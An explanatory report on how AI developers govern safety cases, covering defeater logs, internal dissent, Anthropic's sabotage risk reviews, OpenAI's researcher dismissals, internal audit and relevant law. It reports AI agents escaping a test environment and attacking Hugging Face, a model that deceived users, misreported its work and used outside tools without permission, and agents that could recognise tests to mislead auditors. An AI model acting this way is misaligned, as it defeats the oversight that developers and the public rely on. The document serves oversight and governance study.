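The main aim of Assurance 2.0 is to leave no credible doubt that could change the decision, and numbers are secondary. While a doubt about a claim (a "defeater") is unresolved, that claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it in the argument.

This difference can affect whether a system is approved. Suppose the missing logs lower confidence in the monitoring premise from 95% to 85%. The chance that all five premises are true falls from 77% to 69%, and an approver who would have accepted 77% may well also accept 69%. Under Assurance 2.0, the same discovery stops the approval until someone connects the tool to the monitor, removes the agent's access to the tool or shows that the missing logs cannot affect the conclusion.

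No team can remove every doubt, so Assurance 2.0 lets authors accept *residual* doubts whose combined risk is negligible. Ten minor warnings from an automated code check might be acceptable where a hundred would not be. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is difficult for frontier AI, where a developer may rely on monitoring because it cannot foresee every new kind of attack. If some doubt about the monitoring remains, the developer has to estimate the harm from those unforeseen attacks. The approver also has to watch who decides which doubts are credible, since a committee can easily dismiss an awkward one.

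A high number can also reflect what people believed before they saw the evidence. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's invented examples, the assessors start out about 98.5% confident that a program is correct, and their confidence rises to 99.5% after it passes its tests. But an incorrect program would also pass 33% of the time, so the tests added little. The engineers who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" could have produced a high figure in the same way. Assurance 2.0 includes *confirmation measures*, which compare how likely the evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. However, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that two reviewers found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

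In the same example, Bloomfield and Rushby added a check that the program's specification was clear enough to test against, and the share of incorrect programs that passed fell from 33% to 13%. All the figures are invented, but a team can vary them to see which extra check is likely to help most, even when nobody trusts the absolute values. A number is also useful when it comes from repeated trials, such as the monitor's catch rate, or when the stakes are low enough that the company can use a rough estimate to decide when to stop testing. If the decision depends on a probability of harm, the developer should put that probability in the top-level claim and argue for it directly.

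The final decision on an agent that could cause severe harm is better based on a list of unresolved doubts than on a numerical estimate, because the approver can act on each doubt. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were worried specifically about how a rubber seal would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. Words can also mislead, as when American decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Each entry therefore needs to state what would happen if the doubt were correct, who is investigating it and what result would settle it. If a team can offer only a percentage for a premise, the approver should ask what would have to be true for the premise to fail.

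## Criticism from inside the organisation

An approver can work from a list of open doubts only if employees add their doubts to it. The first person to notice a gap in monitoring is probably an employee, perhaps a junior one, who may lose something by reporting it. The company needs a reliable way to handle such reports that employees believe is safe to use.

### One doubt from start to finish

The committee ruled the engineer's email about missing logs out of scope. Suppose she could instead have entered her doubt in a list of defeaters open to any employee.

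She would first have to state her doubt precisely: the agent can change settings on live servers through the configuration tool, and the monitor receives nothing from that tool. Anyone with access could check this by running a command through the tool and looking for it in the monitor's records.

The person responsible for the side warrant then attaches the doubt to a claim, in this case the logging module's guarantee that every action reaches the monitor within one minute. The argument for detection relies on that guarantee, so it loses support too. To call the doubt out of scope, the committee would now have to explain how the guarantee can hold when a tool sends no logs.

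The head of logging owns the claim, so she has to answer. She connects the tool to the monitor within two days and adds a sample of the new logs to the entry. But she can't close the entry herself, because she would be judging her own work with a launch date approaching.

A reviewer from security operations, who doesn't report to the head of logging, sends a harmless command through the tool and times it. The log takes nine minutes to arrive because the tool sends its records in batches. The monitor may then need four minutes and the engineer on duty another five, so the total could reach 18 minutes, but the premise allows only ten. The head of logging told the truth, but her repair was not good enough, so the reviewer leaves the entry open.

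The approver now learns that a full repair will take two more weeks. She could delay the launch or accept the gap under her own name. Instead, she approves the agent but withholds its access to the configuration tool until a repeat of the test takes less than a minute.

The engineer who raised the doubt should see the answer before anyone closes the entry, since she may know the tool better than the reviewer. She might point out that the trials with planted attacks never used the configuration tool, so the monitor's 95% catch rate may not apply to it. That would be a new defeater against the detection module, assigned to a different owner.

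Even with this procedure, hundreds of trivial entries could hide a serious one, so somebody has to sort them, and that person can dismiss a doubt as easily as the committee did. If managers reward teams for closing entries, teams will close them too readily. The approver would learn more from the number of entries that reviewers refused to close than from the number closed.

### How Anthropic criticised its own risk report

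Anthropic documented an internal review of this kind in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's model Claude Opus 4 would, on its own, take harmful actions that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

They were moderately confident that Opus 4 did not have consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being detected. They did not think these general claims were enough by themselves, so they also analysed the most obvious routes to sabotage one by one.

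*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* explains that the document was called a risk report because it did not argue that the risk fell below a level fixed in advance. The paper adds that in other fields the term "safety case" implies a rigour that AI safety has not reached.

Two members of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote the internal review. The team checked the report's facts and had the same information as the authors, including evidence that the report left out. It worked with the authors through several rounds of revision, then stated in writing how confident it was in the conclusions. METR (2025) reviewed the report in parallel and disclosed that it had received an unredacted draft of the internal review. METR could use that draft to decide where to look, but having it also made the two reviews less independent.

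Both sets of reviewers agreed with Bowman and colleagues about the level of risk, but they disagreed with parts of the argument and evidence and suggested improvements for later reports. Bowman and colleagues accepted most of the criticism. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they published without waiting for consensus and listed some possible improvements in an appendix. Readers received the reviewers' remaining objections with the report.

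The work also changed what Anthropic did. Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their list of threats, which matters because testing cannot make up for an incomplete list. They also reported changes to training that were meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. They credited these changes to the drafting and both reviews together, so the internal team's contribution is hard to isolate.

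A reviewer who helps to revise an argument over several rounds may become attached to it. The finished report also doesn't show which mistakes the reviewer caught, but a company could solve this by keeping the reviewers' objections to the first draft.

The pilot was also a weak test of whether reviewers can stop a release. Anthropic (2025) had already determined that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold at which its policy would require such a report, so no decision depended on the result. The model was already on sale while the reviewers worked, and they agreed with the report's conclusion, so they did not have to delay a launch. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* praised the report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model, but found its conclusion unsurprising.

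The stress-testing team continued this work in 2026 with a review of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) again received a draft. Anthropic let its technical staff read the unredacted text, so engineers outside the team could also compare the full argument with what they knew about their own systems.

Anthropic's August 2026 report included a list of the company's own lapses. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), one involved unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources, which would be a confirmed defeater against the monitoring premise in the coding-agent case. Another was direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Publishing such a list gives employees some evidence that the company can tolerate bad news about itself, although it matters a good deal whether critics found the lapses before they could do harm.

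### Assigned critics and sincere ones

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured plan, whatever she thinks of it. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested this practice in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). They compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with people who had been told to argue for one. The three versions of the assigned role differed in whether the rest of the group knew the advocate's real opinion and whether it matched her arguments. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did.

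One plausible explanation is that people feel less need to rethink their position when they know their opponent is playing a part. However, the experiment measured how people solved a problem in a short discussion. Specialists looking for a flaw in a technical argument might react differently, because a flaw such as a tool that sends no logs exists whether or not the devil's advocate who found it was sincere.

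Anthropic assigned its stress-testing team to check the report but let the members reach their own verdict, so the team was not a devil's advocate in this sense. They agreed with the report's main conclusion. A company can set up this kind of review by choosing reviewers who already have doubts and giving them time to investigate.

Another technique is the *pre-mortem*, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised it, wrote in a 2007 Harvard Business Review article that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited *Back to the Future*, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington.

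Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain imagined events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or merely possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they treated the event as certain. Whether it was in the past or the future mattered much less.

The study therefore doesn't support Klein's word "correctly". An imagined event has no real cause to check the explanations against, so the 30% can at most describe how many reasons people gave. A longer list may include a hazard the team would otherwise have missed, or just more bad guesses.

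The method takes little time, so it is worth trying anyway. The coding agent's developer could ask each team to imagine that the agent took down a customer's servers in its second month, and give everyone ten minutes to write down how it happened before anyone speaks. The junior engineer who knows about the missing logs would then be answering her manager's question rather than challenging the launch. The developer would add each plausible story to the log as a defeater, so somebody would have to answer it.

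### What keeps people quiet

Deadlines can stop a company from acting on an employee's warning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, says the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could ship on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

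This doubt resembles the one about the coding agent's monitor, except that nobody seems to have answered this one. The executives replied about the schedule, which has no bearing on whether a monitor works. In a defeater log, the entry would have stayed open, and whoever let the tests continue would have had to accept the risk under their own name.

The account comes from messages the newspaper saw and employees it did not name. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. The warnings also look better in hindsight, because journalists have less reason to report warnings that came to nothing. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that before the breach OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several other signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments.

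Reporting lines can also discourage criticism. In 2026, OpenAI moved its safety work inside its research organisation. WIRED reported that the interim head of safety systems would report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. According to an internal memo, OpenAI made the change because faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate.

Safety staff who work alongside researchers can learn of a change before it is finished. But the same executive is now responsible both for making research progress and for hearing objections that would slow it down. An employee who expects to be overruled may decide not to object. A company could keep the integrated team and also let critics take their objections to someone who doesn't run research, such as a board committee.

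Secrecy between teams can prevent doubts from arising. If the coding agent's monitoring staff don't know that the next version will write out less of its reasoning, they have no reason to question a monitor that reads that reasoning. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed the design of its models to let them think for longer before writing each piece of reasoning. Companies guard such designs closely because competitors could copy them, so few employees may know the facts that matter most to a monitoring team.

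### The dismissals at OpenAI

Three OpenAI researchers who had objected to this kind of design lost their jobs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had led an influential paper on monitoring models' reasoning, which Jasmine Wang co-authored. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

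Balesni had used internal channels first. In August, he and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He shared the proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times, says he also shared it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, who was helping METR with the investigation. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets from the proposal.

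On 1 September, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's newest model, Astra. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt, and they asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies that he was The Information's source.

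The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissal. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Wang says the company told her only that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove it, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

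OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the investigation had found a breach beyond anything in the researchers' public letter, but did not say what it was. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

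The denials settle very little because, as Understanding AI points out, a company that had punished employees for criticism would have strong reasons not to admit it. Employees who had leaked secrets would have similar reasons to deny doing so. The messages might have helped to settle the matter, but they disappeared, which left less evidence for either side. A written statement of what each person had done, examined by someone independent of OpenAI's management, would be much better evidence than another public exchange.

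Remaining employees have to decide what to do without that evidence. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees can't tell what could get them dismissed. OpenAI could check whether staff have become more reluctant to raise doubts by comparing how many they recorded before and after October.

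Employees' legal protection depends on whom they tell. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, who says that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. An employee who takes a doubt about monitoring to METR without permission therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who tells her manager, even if METR is more likely to listen.

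The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's main recommendations, including an open dialogue with outsiders. On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Democrats wanted to know what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November.

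OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors supplied some of the missing rules. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. The rule helps protect secrets, but an employee with doubts about her own managers may not want them to know she has approached an assessor.

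Anthropic has told its employees that they should share information with METR unless it belongs to a listed category, which makes it easier for them to know what they may say. But one of those categories is model architectures, so an employee who thought a new design would make a model's reasoning unreadable could not freely explain the design to METR.

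## Who reviews, who approves and who is accountable

An employee's doubt about the coding agent matters only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Companies outside AI have long arranged this, mostly by making sure the people who want a project to go ahead aren't the only ones who judge whether it is safe.

### The three-lines model

Banks and many other large companies use the *three-lines model*. The teams that run an activity are responsible for controlling its risks. A separate risk function sets standards for those teams and challenges their judgements. Internal audit checks whether both groups are doing their jobs, and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it checks.

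At the company that develops the coding agent, the monitoring team would be responsible for the risk that a tool sends no logs. Someone from the risk function would question the team's claim that its logs are complete, perhaps by sending a test command through each tool. The internal auditors would ask whether anyone had tested the claim, whether that person knew enough to do it, and what the company had done about the result.

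In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, suggested how AI companies could adopt the three lines of defence model. He thought it could close gaps where every team assumes another is responsible, make risk management more effective and help directors oversee managers. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), he added that auditors could give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that audits slow work down, that senior managers can compromise the auditors' independence, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

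Separate roles can make it easier for each group to assume that another has done the checking. The Nimrod safety case had an author, an independent adviser and a customer who reviewed the result, but hardly anyone read it.

### What internal audit can establish

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed design for a frontier developer. A chief audit executive would propose an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it. The auditors could examine the model, the systems around it, or the decisions people make about it.

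| What the auditors examine | A question about the coding agent | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its tests | Do the test scores reflect what the agent can really do? | Quickly, because models and methods of attack keep changing | High |
| The surrounding systems | Does every tool send its logs to the monitor? | More slowly | Medium |
| Decisions and oversight | Did the approver see the doubts that reviewers left open? | Slowest | Low |

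Audits of the model give the most direct information about dangerous abilities, but they don't prevent theft of the model. Gomez and colleagues think audits at all three levels give the most durable assurance, at the highest total cost.

Audit frequency is a problem because major models come out roughly every 110 days, by one estimate. A company that audits once a year would release about three models between audits, and the coding agent's three-month approval could begin and end without an auditor looking at it. More frequent audits would help, but they would take more of the safety teams' time.

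The company could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The executive can limit each specialist's access to what the work requires, and the outsiders make the results more credible.

That access heavily affects what the auditors can find. An auditor could learn from policies and organisation charts that the coding agent's developer has a procedure for reporting doubts. She would need interviews and internal records to learn that a committee had ruled the engineer's email out of scope, and technical logs to confirm that the engineer was right. Since wider access makes leaks more likely, Gomez and colleagues discuss time limits and secure rooms for reading the most sensitive material.

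An internal auditor with good access can establish that a review took place, that the reviewers were competent and had enough time, and that the approver received their findings. An auditor who asked to see QinetiQ's notes on BAE Systems' reports would have found that QinetiQ had not read them. But even excellent notes would not have proved that the Nimrod was safe, because competent reviewers can all miss the same hazard. Auditing the tests themselves is a more direct way to check safety, but an agent that recognises tests could mislead the auditor as easily as the testers.

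In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was giving frontier developers this kind of assurance about their governance as a whole. Outside assessors mostly tested particular models and safeguards.

### Who decides at three developers

Early safety policies left internal oversight vague. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes three in which companies said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all given specific people or committees a role in oversight. The table shows the arrangements in their 2025 policies.

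| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the assessment | Staff, in reports on capabilities and safeguards | Staff, in similar reports | Staff, in a response plan or safety case |
| Who reviews it | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, including a stress-testing team | One or more internal councils |
| Who decides | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The councils |
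| Who can stop the activity | Leadership or the board | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A council, by withholding approval |
| Who learns of disagreement | Leadership, and the board's safety committee through its oversight | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case reaches them | The policy leaves this open |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. It reviews the staff's reports, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The *Preparedness Framework* itself allows the company's leadership to approve or reject that recommendation, so the group can't prevent a release.

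The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The committee had earlier recommended "independent governance" for safety, and the changes OpenAI announced in its *Update on safety and security practices* gave the board authority to delay a release. That authority is useful only if the committee hears about a dispute in time to delay the release. A rule that automatically sends the committee every recommendation the leadership rejects would help.

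OpenAI stated in November 2026 that its decisions on whether a model's protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee. This makes the group's review sound optional, though the wording may just be loose. If OpenAI means it literally, someone has to decide which cases the group sees, and that should not be the executive responsible for the schedule.

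Coverage also differs between products and internal tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, applies to models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, to address the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A developer with a similar policy might examine whether the coding agent could disable its monitor, but not the damage it could do by following a careless instruction.

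Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to two named office-holders, so it is clear who is accountable for it. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, high-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a director if the report concerned the officer's conduct.

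Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and built it around regular risk reports. The company's stress-testing team reviews such reports in writing, and technical staff have been able to read unredacted text, so disagreement can reach many more people than it would in a confidential committee. But readers can't stop a release, and an employee who thinks a report is wrong still has to persuade the people who approved it.

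When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind's policy requires a response plan to be approved by bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" Google's Trust & Compliance Council. This wording lets the company choose the council with the right expertise, but it makes it harder for employees to know in advance who will decide. The company could also, in principle, choose the council most likely to agree. Recording the choice and the reasons for it before the assessment begins would largely remove this danger.

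All these bodies depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council because these bodies were responsible for overseeing safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they described the freedom to work with outside experts without fear as "itself an essential safety mechanism". Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. Internal auditors who report to the board would be well placed to find out whether staff still feel free to speak.

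### OpenAI's guidelines for approving a training run

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 describe a stricter procedure for reinforcement learning. After the training team writes its safety case, someone else writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk independently. The training team has to respond. These details come from *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

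Recording the dissent is better than letting a committee rule an awkward email out of scope. How much better depends on who writes the dissent, and the guidelines leave open whether that person must come from a different team. A colleague of the training staff might know the work better, but she would be criticising people who may later review her own. The guidelines also require a response to the dissent, but the response doesn't have to satisfy the person who wrote it, so the approvers should see both documents.

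The safety case then goes to several senior leaders: the head of research for the project or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist. Each can veto the run, so a majority that wants to go ahead cannot overrule one leader who is unconvinced.

Giving several people a veto adds little if they all read the same summary. Suppose summaries leave out 60% of the serious flaws in safety cases, and an approver notices 70% of the flaws that the summaries include. One approver then catches 28% of all the serious flaws. Three approvers who judge independently catch 39%, and no number of approvers could catch more than 40%. A single approver who read the whole document with the same care would catch 70%.

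A company could get more from three vetoes by having each leader read a different part in full. For the coding agent, the head of research could read the training records, the head of safety read the monitoring evidence, and the chief scientist examine the side warrant. All three would also read the dissent.

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the vetoes but objected that all the holders are at the same level of management. He would like the board and members of the technical staff to hold vetoes too. Senior leaders tend to share deadlines and hear from the same subordinates, whereas an engineer may know that a tool sends no logs, and a board member is less involved in the schedule. The vetoes may also be less independent than they look. If the head of safety reports to a vice president who holds another veto, as OpenAI's reorganisation may imply, using the safety veto could mean stopping a run that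 her own manager had approved.

Vetoes for technical staff would need some limits. OpenAI's many employees disagree about how fast the company should move, and 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, according to Korbak and colleagues. If any one of them could permanently stop any training run, the company could hardly train anything. A more practical rule would let an engineer pause a run until someone outside the training team has tested a specific doubt.

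The guidelines also hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable, in their performance reviews, for the safety case and the response to any incident. This is meant to give training teams their own reason to push for safety. But a leader who loses her bonus after every incident has a reason to avoid classifying problems as incidents. It would be better to judge her on how quickly her team reported problems and whether its fixes worked, and to have someone whose pay doesn't depend on the classification decide what counts as an incident.

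Some safeguards don't rely on a leader choosing to stop a run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already begun to put its recommendations into practice. The safety case should also be open to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and auditors should have enough access to check its contents. They could then compare the summary that the leaders read with the evidence behind it.

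The last check is whether the list of residual risks, those that remain after all the safeguards, is complete. Mowshowitz worries about listing risks one by one, although he called the guidelines as a whole a good list to aspire to. A team may address every listed risk convincingly and still suffer harm from one that nobody wrote down. To look for gaps, a reviewer can compare the list with earlier incidents and ask people from other teams to add to it, since rereading it cannot confirm that it is complete. She can also check whether the safeguards would limit damage from an unforeseen cause.

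### How British nuclear operators organise challenge

British nuclear operators work under firmer rules. A company needs a licence to run a nuclear site, and Condition 13 of the standard licence requires it to set up a nuclear safety committee. The committee must include at least one member independent of the company's operations. The company must refer important safety matters to the committee and send the minutes to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the regulator.

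This committee only gives advice, much like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, so an executive can overrule it. But if the company intends to reject any of that advice, it must notify ONR and give its reasons.

ONR also expects operators to arrange independent assessment of their safety cases. The assessors often work for the operator, but they did not help write the safety case, and they examine it more closely when a mistake could do more harm. At least one competent person outside the project should have gone through an important safety case in detail before the committee discusses it. A committee of senior people rarely has time to do this itself.

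Under a similar arrangement for the coding agent, an engineer from outside the five teams would examine the premises and the side warrant, and a committee with an independent member would discuss her findings. No AI regulator has powers like ONR's over a developer's internal decisions, but the company could send any rejected advice to its board and its internal auditors.

Nuclear assessors and committee members have usually spent their careers in the same industry, so they may share its assumptions, just as nearly everyone involved with the Nimrod thought the aircraft was safe anyway. The notification rule can't help if the committee never finds the problem, but it does make it harder for a company to leave a serious objection out of the record.

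### The problem of many hands

If the coding agent causes harm despite all this, somebody will ask who was responsible, and that can be hard to answer. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson explained that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. He called this the *problem of many hands*.

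Thompson argued for judging individuals by their own contributions to an outcome. On his account, an official is responsible if her actions or omissions helped to cause the outcome and she did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if she ought to have known. He rejected two common alternatives. Blaming the person at the top is simple, but she may not have known about the decision or been able to change it. Blaming the organisation, or everyone in it, treats a person who ignored a warning in the same way as the person who gave it.

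Suppose the agent uses the configuration tool to take down a customer's servers. The junior engineer reported the missing logs by email, so she did what anyone could fairly expect of her. The committee members who dismissed her email as out of scope are largely responsible. The approver never heard about it, but she is partly responsible too if she should have asked which doubts the committee had dismissed.

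Job titles alone would not be enough for this kind of judgement. According to a New York Times article copied on Pan-African News Wire, OpenAI employees told the newspaper that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. If that is right, an inquiry would have to find out what each of the three knew and what he could have changed. It might still find Altman responsible for how he had delegated the work.

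A company can make accountability clearer by naming the responsible people in advance. One person is accountable for each premise, another for the side warrant, and the approver for the decision to go ahead despite the remaining doubts. This makes it harder for everyone to shift responsibility to someone else after an accident. More importantly, people who know they will have to explain a decision have a reason to ask questions before they sign.

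Naming an accountable person solves only part of the problem. That person may lack the time, access or authority to do the job, in which case the company has mainly chosen whom to blame. Some harm also comes from reasonable choices that combine in ways no one could have been expected to foresee. And outsiders can't tell from a name on a form whether that person did any work, so auditors still need to check.

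### What the law requires inside a company

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to requiring the three-lines model. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its eighth commitment, in the safety and security chapter, requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. Gomez and colleagues point out that the results must reach the board or an equivalent body, but a company can choose how to organise the assurance.

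The code says that the executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management must not also run core business activities that could create the risks, such as research. This could be a problem for OpenAI, which has put research and safety under one vice president, although it could comply by giving the risk role to a different executive. The code also asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by letting staff challenge decisions and not retaliating against people who report concerns.

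California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies more on what companies promise. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how its internal governance ensures that it carries out its safety procedures and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This approach is weak when a company's framework is vague, because the company has promised little that it could break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore examined what 12 companies had committed to, using 65 criteria that included risk governance. A promise that "appropriate bodies" will review a model is much harder to enforce than one that names the committee, the documents it must read and when it must meet.

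SB 53 is more specific about employees. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel through which staff who assess or manage the most serious risks can report a danger. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. A quarterly update could arrive too late for the coding agent, whose approval lasts only three months. The channel is meant for catastrophic dangers and breaches of the Act, so an engineer who knows only that one tool sends no logs may not be sure that it applies to her. A company that wants to hear about such gaps early also needs an ordinary way for staff to report them.

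### A cancelled release and a lawsuit

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that internal review can stop a release. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal, in an account quoted by thezvi, that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was more deceptive and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

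OpenAI gave up a planned release because of these results, which suggests that its internal tests are not only for show. But the decision was easier than some because the company had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and already had a new model to sell. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the new model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest therefore both broadly favoured giving up the release. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted and reviewers distrusted. The decision also doesn't show that a reviewer could have stopped the release against the leadership's wishes. OpenAI still hoped to train future models from the same base.

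California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July attack on Hugging Face "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" when he sued the company on 16 November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

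No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. Its spokesperson pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from those alleged to be risky.

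David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major releases, resigned in October. He wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the solution had to include culture as well as rules and laws (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Robinson knew the published reports unusually well, so his judgement is hard to dismiss, but we can't learn from it which reviews failed or how often.

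The cancelled release is consistent with the lawsuit. Most of the conduct Bonta describes came before OpenAI tightened its procedures, and a company can stop one flawed model while leaving gaps in how it tests others. Internal audit is supposed to settle claims like his that OpenAI broke its own policies. Audit reports to the board's committee dated before July, with a record of how managers responded, would be better evidence about the company's culture than either the cancelled release or the complaint.

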